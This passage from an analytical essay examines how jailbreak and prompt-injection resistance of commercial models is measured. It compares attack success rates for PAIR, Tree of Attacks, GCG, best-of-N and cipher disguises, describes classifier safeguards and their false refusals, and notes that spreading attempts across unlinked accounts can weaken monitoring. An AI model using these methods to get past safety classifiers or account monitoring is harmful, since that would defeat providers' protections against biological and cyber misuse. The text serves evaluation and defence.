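The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer models overstates the improvement, because the attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI therefore describes the low scores as expected. It also warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from Luna refusing more requests, including legitimate ones.

Astra's training included attacks from some of the same attacker models, which could also raise its score. To check for this, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training. The table combines the two halves, but even if all of Astra's cybersecurity failures were on prompts from the unfamiliar attacker, it would still have refused 83% of that attacker's cybersecurity prompts. The result is good evidence that Astra resists these prompts and others like them, but weaker evidence that it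 would resist an attacker who revises a prompt after each refusal.

The second test allows for this. The attackers hold conversations with the model and change their strategy in response to its answers. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them, so its score is the equivalent of

1 − ASR@*n*.

An evaluator would need this measure to compare the results with those of best-of-N or PAIR. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, but shows the results in a graph without stating the values.

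The card gives a figure for repeated attempts at prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, using 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated an 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted an average of 99.79% of attacks per query. If each attempt had the same 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The two tests used different attacks, but their results also differ partly because OpenAI measured success per query and Gray Swan measured it within 15 attempts.

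### Testing the model with its safeguards

OpenAI ran both of its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that protect the public service. It tested the complete system separately and reported those results mainly as a list of the testers' findings, with no attack success rate.

One part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours on an A100 or its equivalent, counting only the computation for the model under attack. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 such hours to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without redesign. Chao and colleagues reported that GCG took 1.8 hours per search on Vicuna. At that rate, 200,000 hours would be enough to search for about 110,000 suffixes. OpenAI's testers could often read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which customers cannot see. They found new jailbreaks that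 produced help with developing software exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

Four outside companies also attacked the protected system and could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a prompt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to get the model to give forbidden help, and the testers then measured how much capability the model lost. Most benchmark judges apply a looser standard and count a clear attempt to help as a success, even if the result is useless.

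Tests of GPT-5.6 show how much safeguards can change a result. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's tests, the model had 83.0% task performance on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, under one automated jailbreak with blocking off. The same attack scored 10.0% before OpenAI added further protections and 0% afterwards. The 83.0% would be a poor estimate of the risk from the public service, and the 0% applies only to an attack that OpenAI already knew about.

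### How classifiers work and what they cost

Astra's safeguards include classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations as it writes. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it. A second system scans messages in every conversation with a fast classifier, which passes any about biology or cybersecurity to a slower reasoning model that checks whether the reply breaks the rules.

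Biroli's results on small open models suggest that monitoring activations might help defend against best-of-N, but OpenAI's card includes no test of its classifiers against random misspellings.

The main drawback of these systems is that they also block harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) measured this for a system at Anthropic that screens both prompts and replies. The system reduced the success rate of synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required rose by 23.7%. People had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version, and none found a universal jailbreak that got it to answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

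Newer systems appear to accept more false alarms. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its classifiers, meaning they block a request unless it looks very clearly safe. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, than for its predecessors. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions causes the service to switch to Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining sessions were harmless.

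SecureBio, a nonprofit, measured both kinds of error on OpenAI's models with a test called BioTIER. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. An attack success rate would reflect only the first change.

### Outside tests of commercial models

Franco, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran PAIR and other attacks on three Anthropic models through their public programming interface. The tests used 7,826 harmful requests, far more than HarmBench or JailbreakBench contains. PAIR ran eight streams of up to 12 rounds each, or up to 96 calls per request, close to its original budget. Five language models from different companies reviewed each apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed that the reply was harmful.

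| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| Tree of Attacks | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not run |

The PAIR results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 cover different parts of the list of 55 subcategories, because Franco completed only 38 for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5. Cybersecurity requests account for nearly all of the difference in success rate between the two models. PAIR succeeded on 18.5% of them with Opus 4.8 and 0.3% with Fable 5. On all other requests, its success rate was between 5% and 6% for each model.

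Fable 5 also returned nothing for 44% of the attempts with Tree of Attacks and persuasive rewriting, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Franco interprets the empty replies as the model declining to engage, and says that his tests don't represent the filters in public products. But a filter in the programming interface could also produce empty replies, in which case the figures for Fable 5 would partly measure Anthropic's classifiers. Among the attempts that got a non-empty reply, Tree of Attacks succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5.

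The choice of judge made an even larger difference. The scorer that guided PAIR marked a reply as a jailbreak for about 49% of the requests sent to Opus 4.8, but the panel confirmed only 15.5% of these, which gave PAIR a success rate of 7.7%. The true rate could be higher, because each false alarm ended a search that might have found a real jailbreak later.

A newer version of a model isn't always harder to jailbreak. The single persuasive rewrite succeeded on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.6% of those to its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacker model for the later test, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The result is still a good reason not to assume that an old score applies to a new release.

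Franco did not run best-of-N, and the low success rates for fixed disguises are a poor guide to how well it would work. He tried six disguises per request and counted every attempt separately. The 80 successes on Opus 4.8 came from nearly 47,000 attempts, a rate of 0.17%. If every attempt on every request had that chance of success, making 1,000 attempts per request would succeed on 82% of the requests. The real figure would probably be much lower, since some requests are far harder than others. Random misspellings might also work better or worse than ciphers.

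Other outside tests measure resistance to known jailbreaks. 0DIN, a company that keeps a catalogue of them, found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although it lost access to Fable 5 before it had finished testing. These numbers suggest that Anthropic has become better at blocking known techniques, but they don't measure how many new ones an attacker could find.

People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak of a commercial service. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 with a prompt soon after its release, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. According to IT Brief New Zealand, its four measures include how much capability the jailbreak provides and how broad that gain is.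 A benchmark that scores every success as 1 cannot record these differences.

### Testing is easier for some researchers than others

Independent researchers risk losing their accounts when they test commercial services. After OpenAI suspended theirs, Limbach and colleagues also decided against attacking Anthropic's models. They instead tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model protected by a classifier whose details its provider doesn't disclose. With 128 attempts per behaviour, the two existing attacks they tried succeeded on 22.5% and 27.5% of behaviours. Their own attack, IHO, succeeded on 92.5% after training only on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. The rates fell when the researchers corrected for judging errors, but IHO's remained high. An attacker can therefore train an attack on an open model and still succeed against a guarded service, at least with this provider.

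Cost is another obstacle. Franco gave up on running PAIR against Fable 5.1 after using up his credit. Testers who work with the developer have fewer of these problems and can see more of the system, but the developer chooses them and decides what counts as success.

### Which attacker should a test assume?

OpenAI's tests with privileged access assume a more powerful attacker than any customer. This makes sense for a developer that wants to find weaknesses before other people do, and it fits the view of Nasr and colleagues that a defence should withstand an attacker with ample resources. But these tests can't show how often ordinary misuse succeeds. Ehghaghi and colleagues hold that a weakness matters in practice only if the result is worth the resources an attacker needs to obtain it.

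OpenAI's threat model for biological weapons is closer to this second view. The company expects a novice to need repeated, tailored help with problems at many stages, so it worries less about one harmful reply getting past one layer of defence. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make the whole process difficult. An attack success rate would overstate this kind of risk, because a behaviour counts as broken after a single reply.

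In cybersecurity, the same measure could understate the risk. OpenAI considers the case of users who split an attack into individually acceptable requests and spread them over several sessions, accounts or products. No single reply needs to be harmful, so GCG, PAIR and best-of-N would not detect the attack.

The need for repeated help also explains why developers care so much about universal jailbreaks. Suppose that a project needs ten harmful answers, that PAIR takes 20 prompts to obtain each one, and that the provider closes an account after 50 suspicious prompts. The attacker would need 200 prompts and therefore four accounts. With a universal jailbreak that worked every time, the attacker would need only ten prompts and one account. Of the three attacks, only GCG has a standard version that searches for a universal jailbreak.

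Account monitoring also changes how success grows with the number of attempts. OpenAI can apply a stricter version of Astra's refusal rules to accounts it considers high-risk, and may restrict or ban them. An attacker's early failures can therefore make later attempts less likely to succeed. The best-of-N formula assumes that attempts don't affect one another, which is reasonable for a model tested in isolation but not for a service that keeps track of its users. A forecast from the first 100 attempts would be too high for someone who keeps using the same account. It could still be about right for someone who spreads the attempts over many accounts, if the provider doesn't link the accounts.
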